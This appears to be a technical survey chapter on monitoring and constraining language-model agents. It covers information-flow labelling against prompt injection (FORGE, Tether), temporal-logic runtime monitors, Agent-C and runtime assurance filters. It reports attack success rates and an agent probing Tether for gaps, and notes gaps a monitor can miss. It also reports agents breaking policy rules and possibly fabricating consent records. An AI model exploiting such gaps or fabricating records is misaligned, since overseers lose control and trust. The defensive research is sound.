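The symbol `:-` means "if", and similar rules define `HasSecret`. The last line blocks any outgoing message that depends on both untrusted input and secret data. It is meant to stop an outsider from getting the agent to send secrets out of the company. The rule doesn't apply if the agent sends a secret outside by mistake without having read anything untrusted.

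FORGE assumes that everything a model writes depends on every message in the history it received, so one untrusted document taints all of the model's later output in that conversation. Recording dependencies that don't exist makes FORGE refuse actions unnecessarily, and missing real ones can let violations through. FORGE's guarantee requires complete mediation and accurate records, so it doesn't cover a network connection that an agent's code opens without using the libraries FORGE monitors.

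Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare two policies on AgentDojo, with gpt-4o as the agent. One policy comes from FIDES, another system that labels an agent's data, and blocks consequential actions once the model's context contains untrusted text. The other is their own provenance policy, which checks, for each action, whether the user asked for its effect and where its target came from. In every configuration below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The percentages are averages over five rounds, which together had 4,745 runs with attacks and 485 without.

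| Added defence | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Limiting the available tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FIDES policy in FORGE | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Provenance policy in FORGE | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Checking the individual action almost doubled the number of completed tasks compared with the FIDES policy, at nearly the same attack success rate. Task completion was still 21 percentage points lower than with no added defence. The comparison covers only FIDES's policy, not the whole system, whose planner can also hide tool results from the model. The benchmark counted some attacks as successful even though FORGE had blocked them. Without those, the attack success rates were 0.3 per cent for FIDES's policy and 0.2 per cent for the provenance policy. The remaining successful attacks involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE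 didn't check in this test.

The dependency record also supports rules about approval. In a multi-agent system that consults a drug database, each agent had to get a supervisor's approval before every session. Palumbo and colleagues counted 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. The system answered correctly in all 15 trials either way.

A monitor's refusals can help an agent finish its task. FORGE raised the success rate in simulated customer service from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks (600 runs per condition) and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks (1,368 runs per condition). The monitor returned the reason for each refusal, so the agent could correct its next call. The airline gain came from two of the three models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell slightly.

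### Tether: observing what a command does

When an agent runs code, the record of its tool calls may contain only "run this script". To find out what the script does, Tether runs it in a temporary layer over the file system, so its changes don't touch the real files. Tether also traces the script's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. It holds outgoing network requests until it has checked them.

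Tether translates what it observes into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files; otherwise it discards them. Network requests can't be undone this way, so Tether checks each one against everything the command has done so far before forwarding it.

System calls show which files a program opened but not how it used their contents. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote only a fixed sentence. A search with `grep -r` opens every file in a folder, so it may raise the context's label to Sensitive even if the output contains nothing sensitive.

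| System | What it must trust | What it over-approximates |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | User's request, interpreter, tags, policies, some tools | A value extracted from untrusted text stays untrusted |
| FORGE | Interception of every relevant action, recorded dependencies, identities, policy | A model's message depends on its whole input history |
| Tether | Operating system, tracing, file layer, network proxy, translation into actions, Lean's software, policy | A program's output depends on every file it has read |

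### What Tether proves in Lean

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language in Lean. They proved some properties for all policies, including that refusals take precedence and rule order doesn't matter, as in Cedar. For the 24-rule policy in their experiments, they also proved seven statements about every run the policy allows, of any length. A language model helped write these proofs, which Lean checked.

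One of the seven states that Secret data never enters the model's context, provided that the context holds no such data at the start. The central step is short. Let $T$ be the context's confidentiality label, with $T \sqsubseteq \text{Sensitive}$ at the start. Only reading a resource or receiving data from the network can change $T$. If the resource has label $\sigma$, the new label is $T \sqcup \sigma$, and the policy allows the action only if $\sigma \sqsubseteq \text{Sensitive}$. Since Sensitive is at least as restrictive as both $T$ and $\sigma$, and the join is the least restrictive label with that property,

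$$T \sqcup \sigma \sqsubseteq \text{Sensitive}.$$

Every allowed step therefore preserves the condition, so it holds after any number of steps. The full proof must also show that labels follow the data, since otherwise Secret text could enter the context from a copy labelled Public.

Tether's Lean proofs cover whole runs, whereas Cedar's proofs cover one request at a time. However, Tether's proofs assume that it inferred the actions correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference by generating random sequences of file operations and by having another agent try to get past Tether on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40 to 0 per cent over three versions as they closed gaps. One gap that the Lean proofs could not have revealed involved hard links, which give the same file a second name.

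### Tether's results and their scope

The main experiments replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command. They ran Auto Mode with its default rules and again with Tether's policy in its instructions.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | False blocks | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | False blocks |
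|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode, Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether blocked every attack in these runs, though on LinuxArena the language model with Tether's policy interrupted harmless work less often than Tether did. Of Tether's 74 false blocks, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files and 7 involved undeclared websites, and a user might well want to hear about both kinds. The other 17 came from over-approximating what the agent had read.

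These figures cover only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes or database queries, runs they couldn't replay, and attacks that depend on the meaning of permitted content, such as a harmful change to code the agent may edit. By their count, 28.2 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 per cent of LinuxArena runs require someone or something to judge content. With a stricter policy that forbids background processes and database access, Tether could intercept a further 36.3 and 71.5 per cent respectively. But a company whose agents need a database can't use that policy, and the 100 per cent figure doesn't apply to its agents. Tether also can't yet read encrypted web traffic outside the test environment, so a working version would need a way to decrypt it.

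The false-block rates may be higher on new tasks, because the researchers refined the shared policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs and set each task's labels and permitted destinations from its description. The runs were also recordings, so the agents couldn't respond to a refusal. Ray's two agents illustrate this limitation.

### Label creep and deliberate release

Joins only make labels more restrictive, so over a long run more and more data is labeled sensitive or untrusted, a problem called label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the size of agent systems and how they divided tools among agents. Both choices strongly affected how far labels spread, but no design entirely prevented the loss of usefulness.

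One response is to track data more precisely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that this is hard for language models because a model processes its context as one stream that may mix many sources, so it is unclear which parts should have separate labels. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 140 scenarios in which no data flowed from the source to the action, and FIDES flagged 94 of them. The paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, flagged 1. On 14 other harmless scenarios with several sources or overlapping topics, NeuroTaint flagged all 14 and FIDES flagged 9. Despite its conservative labelling, FIDES also missed 23 of 40 scenarios in which untrusted data influenced the agent's choices indirectly, while NeuroTaint missed 3.

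*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually affected a tool call and drops the labels of the others. On one agent, it removed half the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9 per cent of episodes. A developer who uses such estimates gets a more useful agent but gives up the guarantee that every label follows its data.

Deliberately lowering a confidentiality label is called declassification, and deliberately accepting untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. A user might declassify a status report after reading it, or endorse an account number after checking it with the supplier. The agent must not be able to do either, because injected text could then lead it to remove the label that was blocking the attack.

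Asking a person every time is slow and can lead people to approve out of habit, while letting a language model decide reintroduces the errors a model makes as a judge. For narrow cases, a small trusted program can be safer. For example, it could read the inventory and release only the number of servers, regardless of what the inventory's text contains. Whoever writes the program still has to consider what several releases reveal together, as in the salary totals example.

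## Checking behaviour over several steps with runtime verification

Labels track where data has been, but many rules depend on the order of an agent's actions, such as sending nothing after a revocation or confirming a purchase before paying for it. A gate can't check such a rule from the current step alone, so it needs some record of the run.

### Access control with and without history

Kaptein and colleagues describe ordinary access control as a rule that ignores the record of an agent's earlier actions. Under such a rule, an agent allowed to read a customer database and send email can read the database first and then leak it by email.

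Some access-control systems do keep a history. In the Chinese Wall model, which Brewer and Nash published in 1989, a consultant may start with any bank's files but may not then read the files of competing banks. Dogwood and the permission issuer that Parkinson and colleagues propose also take earlier events into account. Kaptein and colleagues give an information barrier between a bank's advisers and its traders as an example of a rule that needs more than ordinary access control, but this barrier is close to a Chinese Wall. Their barrier also needs a record shared between agents, because an agent can learn restricted facts from another agent's answer as well as from a file.

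A gate doesn't have to reread the whole trace at every step. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity level read so far and whether a person has approved, and updating them as the run goes on. Each rule $j$ then gives a violation probability $\pi_j$, and the gate combines them into

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1-\pi_j).$$

Two rules that each give 0.5 produce a combined score of 0.75. This is the probability of breaking at least one rule only if the violations are independent, which is doubtful when the same confidential file triggers both rules. Some of the inputs are also not probabilities. One example rule divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has read by the maximum level, so level 2 of 4 gives 0.5 regardless of how often such emails do harm. Kaptein and colleagues list calibrating these scores as an open problem.

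### Always, eventually and until

In Kaptein and colleagues' scheme, someone has to choose the values to keep for each rule. Runtime verification usually derives them from a formula. Leucker, a computer scientist, describes the standard approach as generating a monitor automatically from a specification, often in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula starts from propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "the assistant sends a message", and combines them with "and", "or", "not" and operators about time. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, apply LTL to language-model agents with these operators:

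- $\Box p$, "always $p$": $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\Diamond p$, "eventually $p$": $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- $p \,\mathcal{U}\, q$, "$p$ until $q$": $q$ holds now or at some later step, and $p$ holds at every step before that.

If $r$ means that the user revokes access and $s$ means that the assistant sends something, the revocation rule is

$$\Box(r \rightarrow \Box \neg s).$$

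At every step, if the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing from then on.

"Until" is easy to misuse because it requires its second condition to become true at some point. One of Alamdari and colleagues' example rules is that a shop must not ship a product until it has confirmed payment. The obvious translation, $\neg\text{ship} \,\mathcal{U}\, \text{paid}$, is violated if the customer never pays, even when the shop correctly ships nothing. A policy author who wants only the prohibition has to add the case where the shop never ships: $(\neg\text{ship} \,\mathcal{U}\, \text{paid}) \vee \Box\neg\text{ship}$.

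LTL defines truth over infinite runs, but a monitor has only the trace so far. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use three verdicts that other researchers introduced for conventional software. The verdict is "satisfied" if every continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "violated" if none does (the trace is then a bad prefix), and "inconclusive" otherwise.

A monitor for the revocation rule never reports "satisfied", because the user could still revoke access and the assistant could then send something. Unless the rule is violated, the verdict stays inconclusive. A monitor for $\Diamond c$, the rule that a confirmation eventually comes, can report "satisfied" once a confirmation arrives, but no finite wait proves a violation. For $\Box(p \rightarrow \Diamond c)$, the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed, no finite trace proves either satisfaction or violation. The verdict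 is therefore always inconclusive, and there is no point in monitoring the rule in this form.

### Building the revocation monitor

One way to turn a formula into a monitor is progression. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into the condition that the rest of the run must satisfy. The rewriting relies on the fact that $\Box p$ is true exactly when $p$ is true now and $\Box p$ is true from the next step on. Similarly, $\Diamond p$ is true exactly when $p$ is true now or $\Diamond p$ is true from the next step on. Here is the revocation rule on a trace of three events:

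| Event | What the rest of the run must satisfy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | $\Box(r \rightarrow \Box\neg s)$ | Inconclusive |
| 1. The assistant sends a message | $\Box(r \rightarrow \Box\neg s)$ | Inconclusive |
| 2. The user revokes access | $\Box\neg s$ | Inconclusive |
| 3. The assistant sends a message | False | Violated |

At the first event $r$ is false, so the formula stays the same. At the second event $r$ is true, so $\Box\neg s$ must hold for the rest of the run. The original formula also still applies, but the monitor can drop it because a run with no more messages satisfies it anyway. The third event violates $\Box\neg s$, and no later event can change the verdict. Until then the monitor holds one of two formulas, so it needs only one bit of memory, as Ray found for his gate.

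A monitor is more often an automaton compiled from the formula in advance. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression for agents because an operator can add or remove a rule during a run, and the monitor can identify which rule the agent broke. The remaining formula is also readable enough to put in the model's prompt as a reminder.

Progression may not detect a contradiction immediately. Suppose a second rule requires the assistant to send a receipt eventually, and the user revokes access before it does. The rest of the run must then satisfy $\Box\neg s \wedge \Diamond s$, which is impossible. As long as the assistant sends nothing, though, simple rewriting returns the same formula after every event, and the verdict stays inconclusive. Alamdari and colleagues prove that any "satisfied" or "violated" verdict the monitor gives is correct, but their result doesn't rule out cases like this,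 where it gives neither.

### Adding a deadline

A deadline makes an "eventually" rule falsifiable. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use rules of the form

$$\Box(p \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,K]}\, c),$$

which here would mean that a confirmation must come within $K$ steps of each payment. Their examples are traffic laws, such as one requiring a car to set off within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear.

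The monitor for such a rule is a countdown. Suppose $K$ is 2 and the assistant pays at step 5. A confirmation at step 5, 6 or 7 resets the monitor. If step 7 passes without one, the trace is a bad prefix, and no later confirmation can repair it. One countdown is enough if a confirmation covers all earlier payments, because the oldest unconfirmed payment has the earliest deadline. If each payment needs its own confirmation, the monitor needs a countdown for each.

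Such a monitor is easy to get slightly wrong. The monitor in Wang, Poskitt and colleagues' published definition reports the violation one step late, so it would accept the confirmation at step 8. The error adds only a tenth of a second to the ten-second rule, but it extends the deadline in their rule for an emergency stop at a red light from two steps to three.

A deadline counted in steps also works only if steps keep arriving. A car's control system produces one every tenth of a second, but an agent that stops calling tools produces none, so a monitor that counts tool calls would never reach the deadline. To check a one-hour limit, the monitor needs events from a clock. It can then report the missing confirmation, although a gate still can't make the assistant confirm.

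### Labelling the events

The revocation monitor takes the truth of $r$ and $s$ as given. In practice the user may write "please hold off on emailing people for now", and a component that Alamdari and colleagues call a labelling function has to decide whether that counts as a revocation. Their correctness theorem assumes that this function never makes a mistake. If it misses the revocation, the monitor treats every later message as allowed, whereas missing one outgoing message hides at most that violation.

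They propose having a language model label individual events and the monitor work out whether their order breaks a rule. To test this, they had language-model agents carry out tasks in a truck-delivery planning problem, a text-based cooking game and simulated science experiments. They told the agents to follow rules such as delivering one package before another, but the agents didn't always do so. The researchers then compared two ways of finding the violations in the logs: using the monitor with a language model as its labeller, and using a language model as the only judge. They tested judges with and without examples of violations. One judge also received a correct list of the propositions that held at each step, so any remaining mistakes would concern the rules and the order of events.

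The monitor found violations more accurately than the judges did. Even with small models as labellers, it matched or beat frontier models judging alone. In controlled tests, the models reasoned about time much less accurately as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew. These results agree with Li and colleagues' comparison of VIGIL with a model judging whole traces.

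The test assumes that the formulas are right. Alamdari and colleagues took the correct answers from their own monitor, supplied with perfect labels, so only labelling mistakes could lower its score. They also translated the rules for two of the three environments by hand. A simulated kitchen is also an easier setting than a mailbox, because a program can read the right labels from the simulation's state, whereas someone has to decide whether a message contains personal data.

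### Agent-C

Plain LTL has no way to say that two events concern the same order or the same customer. Agent-C, a system from Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has a rule language that can. For a shop's customer-service agent, a simplified rule might read:

```
before(get_order_details(order_id = o), True,
       find_user_id_by_email(email = .*),
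       output == owner(o))
```

Before the agent looks up an order, it must have identified a user by email, and that user must own the order. Agent-C translates this into first-order logic. If $T_t$ is the tool called at step $t$, $o_t$ the order in that call and $y_t$ the tool's output, the rule becomes

$$\forall t\,\big(T_t = \text{details} \rightarrow \exists t' < t\,(T_{t'} = \text{find user} \wedge y_{t'} = \text{owner}(o_t))\big).$$

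A read-only function supplied by the tool's developer looks up the owner in the shop's database. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the database in the meantime.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses an SMT solver to look for a continuation that satisfies all the rules. If the model requests an order's details before identifying the user, Agent-C rejects the call, because no continuation can add the missing step earlier in the trace. If a rule says that every opened file must later be closed, the solver can always find a continuation that closes the file, so Agent-C allows the call to open it. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver again. If a file is still open, the run ends with an error. The theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without an error.

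Agent-C can intervene while the model is still writing the call. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from a probability distribution. If the developer has access to these probabilities, as with open-weight models, Agent-C has the model write the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument. If the finished call breaks a rule, Agent-C returns to the start of the tool's name and has the model try again, penalising a repeat of the same call. For models available only through a company's interface, Agent-C has to discard the whole output and prompt the model again. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead of executing anything.

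The guarantee comes from the check before execution, so it is the same in both versions. Backtracking mainly saves work. With the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, it cut the average output per model call from about 600 tokens to 359, and the share of tasks completed was 42.1 per cent instead of 36.5.

The claim of 100 per cent conformance comes from tests on τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks to each setting. In these, the customer wants something forbidden, such as another person's order details. Three Qwen3 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 obeyed the rules in every run with Agent-C. The table shows how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did without it, and how many ordinary tasks they completed within the rules.

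| Model and setting | Obeyed the rules without Agent-C, ordinary tasks | Obeyed the rules without Agent-C, adversarial tasks | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 23.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 47.1% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 78.4% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

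The score of 100 per cent is expected, since a call that breaks a formal rule never runs. It doesn't show that the formal rules match the shop's policy, and in one case they may not. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", so it would also allow a refund to a stranger's gift card unless another rule or the refund tool checks further.

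Rules about consent have a different weakness. Some actions require the customer's explicit approval, and Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the model calls to record this approval in the trace. The labelling problem therefore arises again, this time with the agent labelling its own run. If the model misreads the customer or makes up an approval, the trace will still contain the required event and the solver will accept the next step.

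The gains in completed tasks are modest, and part of them may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for a task completed by breaking a rule. Agent-C also increased Qwen3-32B's average time on an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds. Under AgentSpec, the Qwen3 models obeyed the rules in 65 to 86 per cent of ordinary runs, though that result depends on how the researchers wrote AgentSpec's predicates.

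### Predicting a violation

Agent-C intervenes when a proposed call would break a rule. That may be too late for a robot that has left the stove on or a car approaching a junction too fast. ProbGuard, by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, uses the agent's past runs to estimate the chance of a future violation.

To use ProbGuard, a developer first chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another, then adds one to the count of every physically possible move so that a rare move missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero. It converts these counts into probabilities to produce a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

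Suppose, using invented numbers, that after reading a stranger's email the email assistant finishes harmlessly in 80 per cent of runs and opens a customer record in the other 20 per cent. Once the record is open, it finishes harmlessly 70 per cent of the time and otherwise emails the record to an outsider. The probability of staying safe is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.94$ after the stranger's email and 0.70 once the record is open. With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard would raise an alert when the assistant opens the record, before it has drafted any email. In the version for language-model agents, the alert is normally a warning added to the prompt, which may not change the model's behaviour. A developer can choose to halt the agent instead.

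The researchers tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At the threshold that produced no false alarms, the average warning came up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but in three scenarios it came less than a second ahead. In one of these it came only a hundredth of a second ahead, and ProbGuard needs about a tenth of a second per check in this setting. A stricter threshold lengthened the longest warning to 38.66 seconds. The researchers learned each model from 30 runs, which they acknowledge is far too few for the statistical guarantee their method can offer in principle.

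The household test used a language-model agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Warnings in the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agent completed 80 per cent as many tasks as before. Halting the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings.

The Markov assumption limits the model's predictions for rules about history. If no fact in the state records that the user has revoked access, the model gives the same prediction before and after the revocation. The chain also describes agents that received no warnings, and Ray's two agents show why agents may behave differently once warnings start.

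Alamdari and colleagues make predictions without a learned model. They sample several next outputs from the agent's own language model, run the monitor on each and count the violations. If there are too many, the system adds the remaining formula to the prompt, samples again or switches to a safer model. They report that this significantly reduced violations and largely preserved task performance. When looking several steps ahead, their method assumes that no new input arrives after the first step. This assumption suits text generation better than an agent that waits for the result of each tool call.

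### Trusting the monitor

Engineers who put monitors on aircraft have to show that the monitors themselves work. NASA uses Copilot, a language for writing monitors, on experimental vehicles such as drones and rovers. A Copilot program describes streams of values, such as successive altitude readings, and the conditions that should trigger a response. Copilot translates the program into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory and a predictable amount of time.

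*From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a project to generate such monitors for drones from restricted English. The monitors alert the operator when a drone breaks a rule. One requirement is to stay at least 250 feet from other aircraft horizontally or 50 feet vertically. A tool called FRET turns the sentence into temporal logic, and further tools turn that into a Copilot program and then into C. The formal version requires more than 250 feet or more than 50, so a drone at exactly the minimum distance breaks it. The project uses formulas about the past, which are true or false at every step, so they need no third verdict. In this style, the revocation rule would be that if the assistant is sending something now, the user has not revoked access earlier.

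Goodloe (2016), in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, describes what we would need to establish before trusting a monitor to protect a system that can't be verified by other means. The specification has to come from system requirements that experts have validated, and it should also check the assumptions that safety depends on. A rule such as "do not hit a pedestrian" is too vague to monitor, and a precise replacement such as "stay five metres from any object in the vehicle's path" may not be what the expert meant. For the payment cap, an accountant would confirm the formula and the monitor would check that the ledger is up to date.

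The monitor must also be able to observe the data that the specification mentions. Goodloe found that this requirement often delayed projects and sometimes ended them. Copilot reads variables from memory at intervals to avoid altering the monitored software, so it could miss a value that changes between two readings. The assistant's monitor has to receive every event, because a single email can break a rule.

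A fault in the monitored system should not disable the monitor. Goodloe's group ran both on the same processor but in separate partitions, with an operating system that reserves memory and time for each. Many agent monitors run inside the agent's own process, where a crash or a memory leak would stop both. The monitor also should not harm the system it watches. Several monitors may respond at once, and their responses can conflict. For example, one might cut off the assistant's email while another requires it to send the accountant an explanation.

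Finally, the running code has to match the specification. Goodloe's group compared randomly generated Copilot programs with their translations and found several bugs. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, which tries to prove for each monitor that the generated C code behaves the same way as the Copilot program.

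One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on when the average is below 18 degrees and off when it is above 21. The Copilot program works on an endless stream of temperatures, while the C code stores five of them and overwrites the oldest. CopilotVerifier proves that the five stored values match the stream at the start, and that if they match before a step, they match after it. It also proves that both versions switch the heating at the same moments. To cover an arbitrary step, an SMT solver has to prove 44 statements: 10 that values are equal, 30 that the code stays within the bounds of its memory, and 4 about the switching.

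The verifier exposed bugs in Copilot, including memory errors and a function that returned 1 for the sign of zero in C but 0 in Copilot. Scott and colleagues completed it in just under a year using existing tools. The verifier's proofs don't establish that 18 degrees is the right threshold, and in one mode they allow the C code to crash if the Copilot program is undefined on the same input. They are still stronger evidence than Agent-C has, because Kamath and colleagues' theorem covers their algorithm but not the software that implements it.

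Goodloe leaves open what should happen after a violation. An attacker who can trigger a violation on purpose could use the response to shut the system down. Switching an aircraft to a conventional controller may not make it safe again, depending on its state at that moment. In many fields, he writes, designing a provably safe response may be as hard as designing the autonomous system itself.

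## Runtime assurance and how it differs from runtime verification

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) introduces runtime assurance with an F-16 incident over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warning sounded in the cockpit and his instructor shouted over the radio, but he couldn't respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

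The cockpit warnings acted as a runtime monitor, reporting the danger and leaving the pilot to respond. Auto GCAS could also respond to the danger itself, because it had its own manoeuvre and a way to work out when that manoeuvre had to begin.

### The primary controller and the filter

Hobbs and colleagues divide control of a system between two components. The primary controller performs the task, and may be a pilot, a neural network or any other controller that nobody has been able to verify. The runtime assurance mechanism, often called a safety filter, takes the system's current state $x$ and the primary controller's desired input $u_{\text{des}}$, and outputs the input that the system actually receives, $u_{\text{act}}$. It is designed to keep the system safe and, within that constraint, to keep $u_{\text{act}}$ as close to $u_{\text{des}}$ as possible.

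The filter doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can replace the controller without repeating the safety proof, and the proof doesn't get harder as the controller gets more complicated. In principle, a language-model agent could replace the pilot.

### Allowed now and safe from now on

A car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, so it satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall". But it can't stop in time. At an assumed braking rate of 8 m/s², a car at 100 mph (44.7 m/s) needs

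$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{44.7^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 125 \text{ m}.$$

Hobbs and colleagues separate two sets of states to deal with such cases. The constraint set $C_A$ contains every state that satisfies the safety constraints at the moment. The safe set $C_S$ contains states from which a given controller can keep the constraints satisfied from then on. For a car at distance $d$ from the wall and a controller that brakes fully, the safe set is

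$$C_S = \{(d, v) : d \ge v^2/2b\}.$$

At two feet, the car is in this set only if its speed is at most about 7 mph.

The safe set depends on the controller as well as on the car and the wall. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car needs 250 m to stop, and many states are no longer in the safe set. Engineers want the set to be as large as possible so that the primary controller can do more before the filter intervenes.

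### Switching to a backup

The best-known kind of filter uses the Simplex architecture, which adds a backup controller and a switch. If $F(x, u)$ is the state that a model of the system predicts after input $u$, and $u_b$ is the backup controller's input, the switching rule is

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{des}}) \in C_S \\ u_b & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

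If the system starts in the safe set, it stays there. The primary controller's input reaches the system only if it leads to another state in the set, and engineers chose the set so that the backup's input also leads to one. The same argument applies at every step, so it covers a run of any length and requires no knowledge of the primary controller.

Suppose a driver heads for the wall at 40 m/s, a speed from which the car needs 100 m to stop. The driver tries to hold that speed, and the filter makes a decision once a second:

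| Distance now | Distance after one more second at 40 m/s | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 160 m | Allow |
| 160 m | 120 m | Allow |
| 120 m | 80 m, less than the 100 m needed | Brake |

A filter that checked only the current state against the constraint set would also allow the last row, and the next one, until the car could no longer avoid violating the constraints.

The designer must also decide when the driver gets control back. A latched filter keeps the backup in charge until a release condition is met. If it brakes until the car stops, the car ends up 20 m from the wall. An unlatched filter returns control as soon as the driver's input passes the check again, which here happens after three seconds of braking, when the car is 36 m away at 16 m/s. The driver gets one more second at constant speed before the filter brakes again, and the car stops 4 m from the wall. Both filters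 are safe, but frequent switching can wear out machinery and alarm passengers. Auto GCAS latches for a short time, holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

### Changing the input as little as possible

Full braking is a drastic correction if milder braking would do. A second family of filters, called active set invariance filters, chooses the permissible input closest to the one the primary controller wanted:

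$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

Here $h(x)$ measures the safety margin, which is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it, and $\dot h$ is the margin's rate of change. The function $\alpha$ is zero when the margin is zero and increases with the margin. The condition therefore lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all at the edge.

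When the car is 120 m from the wall and moving at 40 m/s, the mildest braking that keeps it in the safe set for the next second is about 3.8 m/s², rather than the full 8 m/s². The car would then be on the edge of the safe set, so full braking would have to follow. The designer can choose $\alpha$ so that gentle braking starts earlier and the driver never feels a sudden stop, but this means interfering while the wall is still far off.

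These filters need more computation than a switch, but some of them don't need a separate backup controller. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) lists the parts that each kind of filter requires. If the designer has worked out the safe set in advance and proved that every state in it has at least one safe input, the filter can find that input by itself. Hobbs and colleagues still advise having a backup in case the filter finds no solution, for example because a gust has pushed the system out of the safe set.

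### A refund that is due today

The distinction between allowed and safe also applies to the payments assistant. Suppose the cap is $1,000 per recipient per day. The assistant has already paid one business customer $500 today, and a $400 refund to the same customer is also due today. The model proposes paying that customer another $200.

The payment would bring the day's total to $700, which respects the cap, so a monitor that checks only the cap accepts it. But it would leave just $300 under the cap, and the assistant could then pay the refund only by exceeding the cap. Whatever it did next, it would break one of the two rules. If $s$ is the amount paid so far and $r$ the refund still owed, the assistant needs

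$$s + r \le 1000.$$

The $200 payment would raise the sum from $900 to $1,100. An anticipatory monitor that checks both rules together rejects it, because the trace would become a bad prefix of the combined rule. A filter that changes inputs as little as possible would reduce the payment to $100. A monitor that rewrites formulas, such as Alamdari and colleagues', may detect such a conflict only later.

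Rejecting the payment keeps the refund possible but doesn't pay it. Runtime assurance can meet the deadline by adding a fallback, such as a small trusted program that can send this refund and nothing else. The filter needs a model of what this program can still achieve in order to start it in time. Suppose the bank takes up to 30 minutes to process a refund and stops processing at 17:00. The safe set then needs a second condition, that at least 30 minutes remain as long as the refund is unpaid. If the filter checks every five minutes, it can leave the refund to the assistant at 16:25. At 16:30 it has to start the fallback if the refund is still unpaid, because waiting for the next check would leave only 25 minutes.

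The guarantee depends on facts outside the trace. The account must hold the money, the bank must finish within its 30 minutes, and no other agent may use up the customer's remaining allowance. A monitor that treats "the refund is paid" as possible at any moment before the deadline would accept a delay until 16:59.

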